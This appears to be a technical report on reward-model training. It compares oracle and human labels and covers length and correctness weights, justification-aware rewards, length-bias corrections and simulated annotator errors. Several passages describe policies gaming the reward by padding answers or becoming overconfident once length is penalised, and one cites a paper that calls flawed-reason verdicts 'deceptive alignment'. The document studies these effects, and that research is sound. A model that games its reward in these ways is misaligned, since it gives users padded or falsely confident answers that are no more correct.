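Fulay and colleagues first suspected that the training data contained political content. They searched it for political keywords, read the matches, and had GPT-3.5 check 1,000 examples from each dataset. About 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets was political. They had removed this material before training the models described above, so explicit political content is unlikely to be the cause.

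Next they looked for shortcuts in the wording. They trained a simple classifier on each data set, using only counts of single words and of two- and three-word sequences. On the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, the classifier showed the same slant as the reward models, which makes shared phrasing a likely explanation there. On the other three data sets, its scores had no clear relation to those of the reward models. This rules out simple habits of wording in most cases, but a large model can pick up on stylistic patterns that counts of short phrases miss.

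Fulay and colleagues left the cause open. One possibility is that many political statements contain factual claims as well as values. In one of their pairs, the left-leaning statement is that investment in clean energy will create jobs, and the right-leaning one is that subsidies distort the market. A reward model could be scoring those claims by how often similar ones were treated as true in its base model's training data. The test statements may also differ in style, since GPT-3.5 wrote them all. The labels were also flawed. When the researchers read several hundred of the generated statements, they found that only 90–95% were objectively true or false.

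The experiment is still a useful warning for oracle-labelled runs. Training on true and false statements about chemistry does not directly constrain how a model scores opinions about unions. Many reward models could fit the training labels equally well but differ on everything else, and a test drawn from the same source as the training data would not distinguish them. But the Pythia models are small and old by 2026 standards, so the size of the slant may not carry over to current models.

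### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

An oracle label based on the final answer does not reward a good explanation. Wen and colleagues trained some policies directly on the oracle reward, with no reward model. In the reading task, the policy got a reward whenever its answer was correct, whatever argument it gave. Its answers improved, but its arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure.

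*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a reward model misses when it learns from outcomes alone. It covers decisions that follow from written rules, such as whether a contract permits something or a basketball trade complies with league regulations. In one example, two responses correctly reject a claim, but one cites a missed deadline and overlooks a waiver that excused the delay. The other notes the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy didn't cover it.

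Zhao and colleagues collected 86,784 responses from six language models. A language model extracted the reasons stated in each response, and a program compared them with a reference. The program checked whether the response used the right rules, judged every condition correctly, had evidence for those judgements, combined them properly and reached the right decision. Zhao and colleagues call a justification complete if it passes all five checks. On average, 40.2% of the correct responses had incomplete justifications.

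They then trained two reward models from the same base, Qwen3.5-9B, on the same inputs. One learned from labels for whether the decision was correct, and the other from labels for whether the justification was complete. The table shows how often each model scores a randomly chosen good response above a randomly chosen bad one, averaged over three training runs. Guessing would give 50%.

| What the test asks the model to separate | Trained on outcomes | Trained on justifications |
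|---|---|---|
| Correct from incorrect decisions | 91.48% | 91.91% |
| Complete from incomplete justifications, among correct decisions | 58.87% | 69.24% |

The outcome-trained model is close to an oracle-labelled run because its labels come from reference answers. It learned little beyond what those labels covered, although its input always included the full reasoning. Training on justifications raised the score on the second test by about 10 points without lowering the score on the first, which makes sense because a complete justification has to include the correct decision. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the outcome-trained model's scores on the second test varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points.

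The benefit was smaller when each reward model chose the best of 16 responses. The share of chosen responses with complete justifications was 59.47% for the outcome-trained model and 60.70% for the other. In a human review of 360 responses, the justification labels agreed with the reviewers 84.2% of the time and missed about a fifth of the justifications that the reviewers considered complete. Some of the gap between 69% and 100% may be due to these labeling errors, so this model can't serve as a ceiling for judging justifications.

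A reward model that writes out its reasons can also reach the right verdict for poor reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 language models' reasons for preferring one answer with those of human experts. It split each expert's explanation into separate points and counted how many also appeared in the model's explanation. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, agreed with the experts' choices about equally often, but o3-mini gave only around half as many of the experts' reasons. In one comparison of advertisements with a 100-character limit, both models picked the same winner. o3's reasons included that the loser had exceeded the limit and left out the product's name, while o3-mini's included the winner's emojis and a heading that claimed to respect the limit.

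Training on verdicts alone lowered the share of the experts' reasons that a model recovered from 25% to 21%, whereas a reward that also depended on the reasons raised it to 37%. The two kinds of training earned nearly identical rewards for correct verdicts, so a developer tracking only that number would have missed the difference. Training on reasons as well as verdicts also improved results on other tests. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, the larger of the study's two models scored 82.0% when trained on both and 75.7% when trained on verdicts alone.

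These labels were human preferences, so the experiment doesn't show how far reasoning would decline under oracle labels. The measure also gives a model no credit for finding a real flaw that the expert missed, and the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that produced its verdict. Wang and colleagues call the problem "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model hiding its aims during training. Their results can be explained without hidden aims, because checking facts is difficult and the model got the same reward without doing it.

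### Finding the cause

The tests below work best when run one at a time. Chandna and colleagues changed the input, the model and the prompts together, then had to hide the stories again to find out which change mattered. Even a single change can be ambiguous. A larger model may know more, but it may also need fewer examples to learn the same thing, so an improvement with size does not prove that a lack of knowledge was the limit. Repeating each run with different random seeds is worthwhile, because a difference of two or three points can easily be due to chance.

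| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Errors cluster in specialist subjects, and the base model can't answer those questions either | Missing knowledge or skill | Train a larger model on the same pairs |
| Accuracy stays near chance at every model size, and a capable person given the same input can't choose | Missing evidence | Add the source document to the input and check that nothing cuts it short |
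| Test accuracy is well below training accuracy and still rises as prompts are added | Too few data | Train on more prompts, not just more pairs per prompt |
| Accuracy is high on the usual test but falls on pairs from another source | An easier feature that predicts the label | Use a shifted test set in which the suspected feature favours the wrong answer |
| The model separates right from wrong answers but not sound from flawed reasoning | Labels that cover only the outcome | Test on correct answers alone, then train on justification labels and compare |

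## Reading the length and correctness weights

No published study appears to report both the length weight and the correctness weight of an oracle-labelled reward model. Researchers have measured how much length influences ordinary reward models and the people who label their data, and a few have done so with correctness held fixed, but always with labels that could be wrong. Measuring the two weights takes only a regression and some rewritten answers, but interpreting them is harder because a reward model trained on perfect labels will usually give some weight to length even though no answer was preferred for its length.

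### Estimating the weights

The experimenter scores every test pair with the finished reward model and fits a linear regression to the differences in reward:

r(A) − r(B) = w_correct · d + w_length · l + remainder

Here d is 1 if only A is correct, −1 if only B is correct, and 0 if both or neither are correct. The length difference l is A's length minus B's, divided by the standard deviation of that difference over the test pairs. The coefficient on d is the correctness weight, and the coefficient on l is the length weight. The equation has no constant term, so it doesn't matter which answer is called A.

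Suppose a run gives a correctness weight of 2 and a length weight of 0.6, and one standard deviation of length is 50 words. In the planet example, "Jupiter." is 31 words shorter than the Mercury answer, or 0.62 standard deviations. Its expected lead is 2 − 0.6 × 0.62 = 1.63. The Mercury answer would have to be about 167 words longer than "Jupiter." for its length to offset its error.

The regression has to include both length and correctness. If the longer answers in the test set are more often correct, the length weight in a regression on length alone will include part of the effect of correctness. The plain correlation between reward and length that most studies report has the same problem.

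Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, define a reward model's reliance on a set of features in nearly the same way, as the coefficients of the best linear approximation to its scores. They stress that the coefficients depend on the test answers as well as on the model. The same model can have a different length weight on another set of answers, so the experimenter has to compare runs on the same pairs. Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt can also change their coefficients, but the constant cancels when the regression uses differences in reward.

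A single length weight assumes that the fiftieth extra word counts as much as the five-hundredth. In *Cheems* (2025), which built Chinese preference data and reward models, human annotators tended to favour the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large, though neither tendency was strong. A straight line fitted to data like that could come out flat and suggest that length has no effect. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* fits a curve instead. Estimating the length weight separately for small, medium and large differences would reveal the same problem with less work.

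### Changing one thing at a time

A regression adjusts only for what the experimenter has measured. If longer answers also contain more lists and technical terms, and these aren't measured, the length weight will include any reward the model gives for them. Rewriting an answer so that only its length changes tests the effect of length more directly.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used this method to test reward models for a bias towards length and four other features. A language model rewrote each answer to make it wordier. But rewriting can also introduce other changes, such as the rewriting model's style, that may affect a reward model's score. So they had the wordy version rewritten again into a plain one and compared the two rewrites, rather than comparing the wordy one with the original. Since both rewrites came from the rewriting model, the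 effect of its style should mostly cancel out.

The rewrites still need checking by hand. In one example, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a long one that also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. A reward model that scores the long version higher may be rewarding the added information rather than the length.

To measure the correctness weight, the experimenter changes the fact and keeps the length the same, for instance by replacing "Jupiter." with "Saturn." Mistakes made this way, like those planted in the training pairs, are probably too easy to spot. Fein and colleagues avoid this problem in their maths triplets by using natural mistakes, sampled from 100 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B at each problem. Each triplet contains a wrong solution, a concise right one and a padded version of the right one. The wrong solution and the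 concise right one are nearly equal in length, so comparing them tests the effect of correctness. Comparing the two right solutions tests the effect of length.

In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a reward model based on Qwen3-32B scored several answers to a question about the capital of Italy. "Rome" scored highest. Adding a true remark about the Eternal City lowered the score, so extra length counted against an answer, at least on this question.

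### Why raw weights cannot be compared

The oracle-labelled run and a run on crowd workers' labels have no common scale, so the one with the larger length weight is not necessarily more biased.

Suppose the correct answer in every training pair has a certain feature that the wrong answer lacks, and the reward model gives this feature the weight w. With oracle labels, the loss on each pair is −log σ(w), which is 0.127 at w = 2, 0.018 at w = 4 and 0.0003 at w = 8. The model ranks every pair correctly at all three values, but the loss has no minimum, so training keeps increasing w, by less at each step. Under gradient descent with a step size of 1, w is about 4.6 after 100 steps, 6.9 after 1,000 and 9.2 after 10,000.

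The size of the weights therefore depends partly on the length of training and partly on regularisation, a penalty on large weights. In this example, the weight settles at about 3.4 with a penalty of 0.005w² and at about 5.2 with a penalty a tenth as strong.

Wrong labels also shrink the weights. If a random 10% of the labels are wrong, the loss has a minimum at w = log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2, and longer training won't push the weight past it. The oracle run can therefore end up with larger weights on every feature, including length, just because its labels contain no mistakes.

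*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model used to pick the best of several answers only has to rank them correctly, so any increasing transformation of its scores works equally well. The scale of the scores does matter, however, when a developer uses them to train a policy. Lamparth and colleagues note that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty that keeps the policy close to the model it started from. Two reward models that agree on every ranking can therefore produce different policies, but the developer can correct a difference in scale by adjusting that penalty.

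Runs can be compared by the ratio of the length weight to the correctness weight, and by accuracy on conflict pairs, where the correct answer is the shorter one. Multiplying every score by ten changes neither measure. The ratio may drift during training if the model learns to use length before it learns to recognise correct answers, so the experimenter should compute it at several points.

### A length weight that no annotator caused

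The right value for an oracle-labelled run to have is not obviously zero. A small invented example shows why.

Let d be 1 if A is the correct answer and −1 if B is, with equal probability. The labels always identify the correct answer. The reward model can't observe d directly, but it gets a noisy signal of correctness, s, from reading the two answers, along with their length difference, l. Given d, s and l are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, where s has mean d and l has mean 0.3d. Correct answers are thus slightly longer on average, but in 38% of pairs, the conflict pairs, the correct answer is shorter.

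The loss is lowest when the difference in reward equals the log odds that A is correct, meaning the logarithm of the probability that A is correct divided by the probability that B is. Each clue contributes the logarithm of how much more probable it is if A is correct:

from s: −½(s − 1)² + ½(s + 1)² = 2s

from l: −½(l − 0.3)² + ½(l + 0.3)² = 0.6l

Since the clues are independent once d is known, the contributions add up, and the best possible score difference is

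r(A) − r(B) = 2s + 0.6l

On average s equals d, so regressing this difference on d and l gives a correctness weight of 2 and a length weight of 0.6, a ratio of 0.3. Nobody in the example favoured long answers. The model uses length because s alone does not determine which answer is correct, and length provides further evidence.

The table shows how accurate the same model would be with other ratios.

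| Length weight ÷ correctness weight | All pairs | Conflict pairs | Pairs where the correct answer is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% | 74% | 92% |
| 0.3 (oracle-labelled run) | 85% | 78% | 89% |
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| −0.28 | 81% | 88% | 77% |

Using length, the model loses six points on conflict pairs but gains about five on the other pairs, which are more common, for a net gain of one point. Perfect labels therefore produce an 11-point gap between the two groups here, so a similar gap in a real reward model wouldn't prove that its annotators had done anything wrong.

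The ratio depends on the data. If the pairs were balanced for length, the 0.3 in the distribution of l and the length weight would both become 0. The length weight would be negative on programming questions like those in Frick and colleagues' test set, where the correct program was usually shorter.

The ratio of the length weight to the correctness weight also depends on the model. If the standard deviation of the noise in s is 2 instead of 1, the best score is 0.5s + 0.6l, and the ratio rises from 0.3 to 1.2. If the standard deviation is only 0.5, the best score is 8s + 0.6l, and the ratio falls to 0.075. The better a model recognises correct answers, the less it relies on length. AI judges provide some evidence of this. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that Llama3-70B gave results consistent with GPT-4's, while the much smaller Llama3-8B was noticeably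 more inclined to prefer answers lengthened by copying and pasting.

### The annotators' share

Now suppose a reward model trained on crowd workers' labels for the same pairs has a correctness weight of 1 and a length weight of 0.5. Its length weight is lower than the oracle run's 0.6, but its ratio of length weight to correctness weight is higher, at 0.5 against 0.3. Since the two runs differ only in their labels, the crowd workers' labels caused the extra 0.2. The remaining 0.3 would be there even with perfect annotators.

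The two runs, shown in the first two rows of the table, differ by about four points in accuracy on conflict pairs. Their overall accuracy is nearly the same, at 85.2% for the oracle run and 84.8% for the crowd workers' run, so a developer looking only at that figure would conclude that the crowd workers' labels were practically as good as perfect ones.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the kind of label that could produce such an excess. In one pair from RewardBench, the task is to correct a faulty transcription. The rejected answer is a clean, natural rewrite. The chosen answer is a wordy explanation that misreads part of the text, contradicts itself in a list and splits a sentence ungrammatically. The benchmark's makers had picked the wordy answer because it came from a model with a high win rate, and then checked the ranking by hand.

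Careless mistakes that have nothing to do with length can also cause an excess when data are limited. If 10% of the labels in the example are flipped at random and data are unlimited, both weights shrink by almost half, to about 1.1 and 0.33, and the ratio stays at 0.3. With limited data, the same mistakes also make it harder for the model to learn what a correct answer looks like, so the noise in s grows and the ratio goes up.

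One more run can separate these explanations. The experimenter takes the oracle labels, flips them at random at the annotators' error rate, and trains the same model again. If this run's ratio is 0.35, for example, 0.05 of the excess comes from the error rate alone and the other 0.15 from which pairs the annotators got wrong.

### What studies have measured

The best-known figures on length come from *A Long Way to Go* (2023), which trained policies on a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, a set of questions that call for long answers, AI judges preferred this policy to the model it started from in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for a policy trained with a learned reward model. On the machine-generated RLCD data, the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges may have favoured length themselves, which would have raised both policies' scores,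 but they noticed almost no benefit from using the learned reward model instead of the length reward.

The reward models behind these results were weak. The one for WebGPT agreed with only 61.5% of the human labels, and its scores correlated with length at 0.72. The derivation predicts roughly this for a model that is uncertain about what makes an answer good, although annotators' preference for longer answers could also have contributed. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) reports that people preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and simulated annotators 64% of the time.

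More recent correlations tend to be smaller. *PIKA* (2025), which used a reward model to choose among five answers to each of 5,000 prompts, reports a correlation of 0.31 and concludes that length isn't the dominant factor. Still, the model picked the longest answer for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. The two correlations also measure slightly different things, because *PIKA* pooled all its prompts while *A Long Way to Go* calculated its correlation within batches. Neither paper held correctness fixed.

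*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) gave reward models length as an explicit input, alongside measures of toxicity, refusal and similarity in meaning. Length helped less than most of the other measures. It may hardly matter for the labels, or it may already have been available to the models from the answer's text.

The maths triplets come closest to measuring both weights. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested had a statistically significant length effect with correctness held fixed. The length weight was positive for the oldest model, which favoured padding, and negative for several newer ones that penalised it. Training the same base models on oracle labels and testing them on the same triplets would show how much of the effect came from labelling.

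#### People's own weights

The labels themselves have a length weight, which researchers can estimate without training a model. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 ratings from 1,396 people. In each conversation, up to four language models answered the same opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues computed twelve features of each answer, such as length, formatting and refusal language, and measured each feature relative to the other answers in the same conversation. This rules out differences between questions and between raters.

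In a survey before the conversations, participants said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and helpfulness. Features the survey didn't mention, including length, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as the text measures designed to capture those qualities. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. At least part of the length weight in human labels therefore reflects what people want. But nobody checked whether the answers were correct, so some of the weight could also reflect unmeasured correctness.

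Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, held length fixed in a regression on 27,734 pairs of answers judged by people and by three language models. They wanted to find other features that drive preferences, so they removed every prompt with an objectively correct answer. As a result, their data can't be used to estimate a correctness weight. On a separate set of academic questions from Reddit, people tended to prefer shorter, more informal comments, while GPT-5.1 favoured longer, more formal ones. The sign of the length weight can therefore depend on the source of the labels.

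The rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues compares people with reward models trained on data of this kind. The models scored the wordier version higher about 60% of the time. Averaged over all five features, a feature's presence correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. People slightly disliked having more of these features when little else changed, but the models had learned to reward them.

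The training data probably explain this. When only one of two answers used a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. Lists may have been more common in good answers, and a reward model that learned this association would also reward a list added for no reason. The derivation describes the same process for length.

For questions without an answer key, the experimenter needs a substitute for d. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write legal documents at three levels of quality and asked practising lawyers to compare them. The lawyers' choices matched the intended order about 67% of the time. The intended level could replace correctness in the regression, provided that documents at different levels overlap in length. Asking for better work may also produce longer work, and if every good document were longer than every bad one, no regression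 could separate the two weights.

### Whether the length weight should be zero

Removing a reward model's preference for length can make it less accurate, though developers often treat any such preference as an error. In the invented example, removing it lowers accuracy by one point, but the drop can be much larger in practice. When *A Long Way to Go* balanced its training pairs for length, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6% on WebGPT, from 70% to 61.9% on the forum answers in STACK, and from 80% to 73.1% on RLCD. Balancing also discards data, which may account for some of the drop. On WebGPT, a form of data augmentation reduced the correlation with length from 0.72 to 0.35, while accuracy rose slightly to 62.5%. Much of that reward model's dependence on length was therefore not improving its accuracy.

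Corrections for length can also remove too much. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) fits a smooth curve to reward against length over a large set of scored answers, then subtracts the curve from the rewards. The method needs no retraining, takes 30 seconds for 300,000 answers, and raised the RewardBench scores of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points. Most of those models presumably relied on length more than the benchmark's pairs justified.

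The method assumes that the true difference in quality between two answers doesn't depend on their lengths, but in the invented example it does. Fitting a straight line to the reward difference against length alone gives a slope of 1.15. The length weight accounts for 0.6 of this, and the other 0.55 is reward for correctness, which length predicts. Subtracting the whole slope leaves 2s − 0.55l (the last row of the table), which penalises length. The corrected model's accuracy is 81% overall, three points worse than if it ignored length, and 77% on pairs where the correct answer is longer.

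Fein and colleagues avoid this double counting by estimating the correction from correct answers only. They average the reward model's internal activations separately over wordy and concise solutions, take the difference between the two averages, and remove that direction from the activations before the model computes its score. This narrowed the gap between padded and concise solutions in both directions, without reducing accuracy on the concise ones. They aimed to stop padding from making a wrong answer win, not to make reward independent of length in general.

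Answer length alone can't distinguish a successful correction from one that overshot. In *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), a stronger correction made the reward model rank shorter answers higher among 50 candidates. The correction therefore had an effect, but the same pattern would appear if it had overshot.

#### What a policy does with the weight

A better argument for a length weight of zero is that a policy can exploit a positive one. In the training pairs, length is evidence of correctness because whatever made those answers longer also tended to make them right. But padding an answer is much easier than correcting it, so a policy trained on 2s + 0.6l would learn to add words that earn reward without making the answer any more likely to be right. The best weight for ranking a fixed set of answers can therefore be a bad one for training a policy.

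But removing the reward for length can cause other problems. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the scores of a Skywork reward model, minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, using four random seeds per setting. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the policy express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

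They call this reward bias substitution. Once longer answers no longer earn more reward, the policy shifts to something else that the reward model scores too highly. Confidence was an easy alternative. Fein and colleagues tested the same reward model and four others, and all five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with an expression of doubt. The length penalty may also have discouraged expressions of doubt directly, since they add words. The experiment also isn't a clean test of a zero length weight. Several of the newer reward models in Fein and colleagues' study already penalised padding, and a further length penalty would push the weight well below zero.

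Features other than length can also dominate a reward model's scores. *BA-DPO* (2026) cites evidence that reward models favour whatever format the prompt template encourages, and that correcting for length does not remove this preference.

A test on fixed pairs can't show whether a length correction worked. Subtracting the length term that the regression found makes the length weight on those pairs exactly zero and leaves every other weight unchanged, whatever a policy later does with the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that overshot or moved the bias elsewhere, even if the experimenter knows the true reward of every answer in the set. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with the evidence needed to show that it had worked.

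An experimenter should therefore compare a pipeline's length ratio with the oracle run's, not with zero, and then look at the answers each reward model selects. Lamparth and colleagues recommend starting from at least two policies and either training them on the reward or having the reward model choose the best of many sampled answers, which takes less compute. The experimenter then records the resulting answers' correctness, length, expressed confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). If the corrected model's choices are shorter but also more confident and less often correct, the correction has done harm, even if accuracy on the test pairs went up.

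## Realistic annotation to compare with the oracle

To measure how much annotation errors harm the reward model, the experimenter repeats the oracle run with labels that contain mistakes. It makes sense to start with mistakes she adds to the oracle labels herself, because she knows how many there are and where. She tests labels from people and AI judges afterwards.

The pattern of labeling mistakes matters at least as much as their number. If two sets of labels are each wrong on 7% of pairs, adding more labels of the same kind can remove the reward model's errors in one case and leave them unchanged in the other.

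### Random mistakes

The simplest comparison run flips a random share ε of the oracle labels. Take a group of pairs that look the same to the reward model, in which answer A is correct with probability p. After the flips, a label favours A with probability

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

so the distance from an even split shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε. If A is correct in 60% of the group and the experimenter flips a quarter of the labels, 55% of them favour A. The best score difference falls from log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 to log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. A still gets the higher score, as it would at any error rate below one half. With unlimited data, random flips would not change which answer the model ranks first.

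With limited data they are expensive, because telling 55% from 50% takes about four times as many labels as telling 60% from 50%. Fisher information makes this exact. It measures how much one label reveals about the score difference d, and it equals the squared slope of q with respect to d, divided by q(1 − q). Near d = 0, the logistic function has a slope of ¼ and q is about ½, so

information per correct label = (¼)² ÷ ¼ = ¼

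information per label after flips = (1 − 2ε)² × (¼)² ÷ ¼ = (1 − 2ε)²/4

| Share of labels flipped | Information per label, compared with oracle labels | Labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 1.2 times as many |
| 10% | 64% | 1.6 times as many |
| 25% | 25% | 4 times as many |
| 40% | 4% | 25 times as many |

By this measure, 40,000 crowd-worker labels with a random error rate of 25% are worth about 10,000 oracle labels. The calculation assumes weak preferences, which are common even with oracle labels because a single clue in the text often shifts the odds of an answer being correct only slightly. The loss is greater for strong preferences. At d = 4, flipping a quarter of the labels leaves about 2% of the information about the size of d, although it is still easy to tell which answer is preferred.

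In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a way to train reward models on a few trusted labels combined with many unreliable ones. They used Skywork Reward Preference 80K, a public set of preference pairs. They kept the original choice for between 1% and 10% of the training pairs and flipped each of the others with a probability of 5%, 10% or 20%. They trained only the scoring layer on top of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. With 1% trusted labels and a 20% flip rate for the others, their method picked the preferred answer in 77% of held-out pairs, compared with 64% for training on the trusted labels alone. Adding labels that were wrong a fifth of the time therefore improved accuracy. The held-out labels record preferences, so these figures don't measure factual correctness.

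### Mistakes with a direction

Frankel and colleagues also simulated a teacher whose mistakes all come from the same bias. Each item has 20 numerical features, x, and its true reward is a weighted sum of them, w·x. The biased teacher uses (w + μv)·x instead, where v is a random unit vector and μ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the bias. This teacher labels 5,000 pairs, always choosing the item it scores higher. Another 50 pairs have labels based on the true reward with some random noise. Frankel and colleagues fitted linear reward models to these labels with the Bradley–Terry loss and averaged the results over 25 repetitions.

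The teacher is perfectly consistent, so asking it about the same pair again gains nothing. Asking it about new pairs helps only up to a point. At each training step, the labels determine a gradient, the direction in which the model's weights should move. If all the labels come from the teacher, the expected squared error of that gradient is

B² + σ²/N

where B is the size of the gap between the teacher's average gradient and the true one, σ² is the variance of the teacher's gradient from pair to pair, and N is the number of pairs. A larger N shrinks the second term and leaves B² as it was.

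With normally distributed features, two linear scorers disagree on a share of pairs equal to the angle between their weight vectors divided by 180°. In the simulation, w is about √20 ≈ 4.5 long. A random direction in 20 dimensions is usually at roughly right angles to w, so adding a vector of length 1 in that direction turns w by about 13°. At μ = 1, a reward model that had learned the teacher's weights perfectly would therefore rank about 7% of pairs wrongly, whether it was trained on 5,000 labels or 5 million. If the experimenter instead flipped 7% of correct labels at random, the model's error would fall towards zero as she added pairs.

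An annotator who favours long answers is like this teacher, with v pointing towards length. This is why the annotators' share of the length weight, derived earlier, does not shrink as the data set grows.

Even a few trusted labels can reveal such a bias. In the simulation, Frankel and colleagues' method relied almost entirely on the teacher when μ was small and gave more weight to the 50 unbiased labels as μ rose. They then tried real biased teachers on the Skywork pairs, keeping the original labels for only 5% of the pairs and using a weaker reward model to label the rest. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs.

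| Teacher | Teacher's agreement with the original labels | Trained on the trusted 5% only | Trained on all labels pooled | Trained with ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B reward model | 82% | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B reward model | 74% | 66% | 68% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large reward model | 66% | 66% | 64% | 73% |
| Model with a random scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 71% |

Simply pooling the labels helped with the two better teachers and hurt with the two worse ones. The last column calls for more caution. Labels from a teacher that agrees with the original labels half the time carry no information about which answer people prefer, so a five-point gain from them is hard to explain. The best result also came from the second-best teacher. The results have no error bars, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

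### Five simulated faults

Researchers still use the five faults that Lee and colleagues built into B-Pref's simulated teachers. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) applied all five at once and published the settings. Its teacher compares two clips of a simulated robot, each 25 time steps long, by adding up the true reward in each. The last column of the table gives a rough equivalent for an annotator who reads answers instead of watching clips.

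| Fault | What the simulated teacher does | Setting | Equivalent for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short memory | Gives earlier steps less weight | Each step back counts 10% less | Judging a long answer by its ending |
| Skipped questions | Gives no label if neither clip is any good | Both rewards below 10% of the average | Refusing to choose between two useless answers |
| Ties | Gives an evenly split label if the rewards are close | Difference below 10% of the average | Marking two answers as equally good |
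| Randomness | Picks the better clip with a probability that rises with the difference | σ(12 × difference) | Missing subtle errors more often than obvious ones |
| Mistakes | Reverses the finished label | 10% of labels | Clicking the wrong button |

These faults affect a reward model in different ways. Mistakes flip labels at random, as described above. Short memory biases the labels, because the last five steps of a clip carry 44% of the weight. A robot that stumbles early and finishes well will always beat one that does the reverse. Skipped questions remove pairs without making any label wrong, and ties pull the scores of the two clips together.

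Random annotation error that depends on the difference in quality between two answers does not transfer directly to an oracle-labelled run. An answer key records only whether an answer is right or wrong, so every pair of one right and one wrong answer has the same difference and would have the same chance of being mislabelled. To imitate people who miss subtle errors, the experimenter needs a measure of how easy each error is to notice, such as the share of several language models that catch it.

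Kim and Choi trained reward models on both oracle and faulty labels, then trained robot policies on those rewards. Each simulated user wanted a particular style of movement, such as running at a certain speed, and a score from 0 to 1 measured how well the user's policy matched that style. With the conventional method of training one policy per user, faulty labels lowered the average score in five of eight comparisons and raised it in three. In one task with 12 users, the average fell from 0.341 to 0.311, and in another it rose from 0.250 to 0.309.

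This is poor evidence that the faults are harmless. Kim and Choi trained every reward model until it agreed with at least 90% of held-out oracle labels, so the faults could change which errors remained but could not make the model much less accurate overall. That rule made sense for their purpose, which was to study why some accurate reward models are hard to train a policy on. An experimenter who wants to measure how much annotation errors reduce accuracy should instead fix the number of labels and let accuracy fall. She should also switch on one fault at a time, as Lee and colleagues did.

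### Limited attention

B-Pref's teacher has the true reward to work from, and the faults then distort its choice. A person may never notice the relevant difference in the first place. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this with one equation:

log-odds of choosing A = η + β × (true difference)

The true difference is how much better A is by the standard the annotator would apply after considering everything relevant. β, which is never negative, measures how much attention the annotator gives to that difference. η is a default that does not depend on the true difference, such as a preference for the first answer shown or the more familiar format. The equation draws on rational inattention, an economic theory that people gather information only as far as it is worth the effort. When information takes more effort to gather, β is lower. Xing treats the equation as a simplified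 description of annotators rather than a strict consequence of the theory.

Suppose the true difference between "Jupiter." and the Mercury answer is 4 in Jupiter's favour, but a hurried annotator has a β of only 0.1. With no default, the log-odds are 0.4, and the annotator picks Jupiter 60% of the time. A careful annotator with β = 1 would produce the same 60–40 split for two almost equally good answers with a true difference of 0.4. A Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish the two cases from the labels, so it fits the same small difference in reward to both. If the Mercury answer's length and fluency also give the hurried annotator a default of −1, the log-odds become −0.6, and Mercury wins 65% of the time. Collecting more labels from equally hurried people would make the 65% estimate more precise without correcting the preference for Mercury.

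Xing proves that choices alone, however many, can't separate the true difference between two answers from attention and defaults. For factual correctness, an answer key removes most of this ambiguity. If one answer is right by the key and the other is wrong, but annotators split evenly, then either they missed the error or a default cancelled out its effect on their choices.

When β is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, inattention only shrinks the scores. For weak preferences, this has the same effect as random flips, with β replacing 1 − 2ε. The information per label is then proportional to β², so halving everyone's attention would quadruple the number of labels needed.

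#### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Attention that varies from pair to pair can do more damage. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. There are no defaults, and annotators compare each pair equally often. The table uses one set of values that fits the example.

| Pair | True difference | β | Log-odds | Annotators choosing the better answer | Share predicted by the Bradley–Terry fit |
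|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 55% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 55% | 63% |
| B and C | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 73% | 65% |

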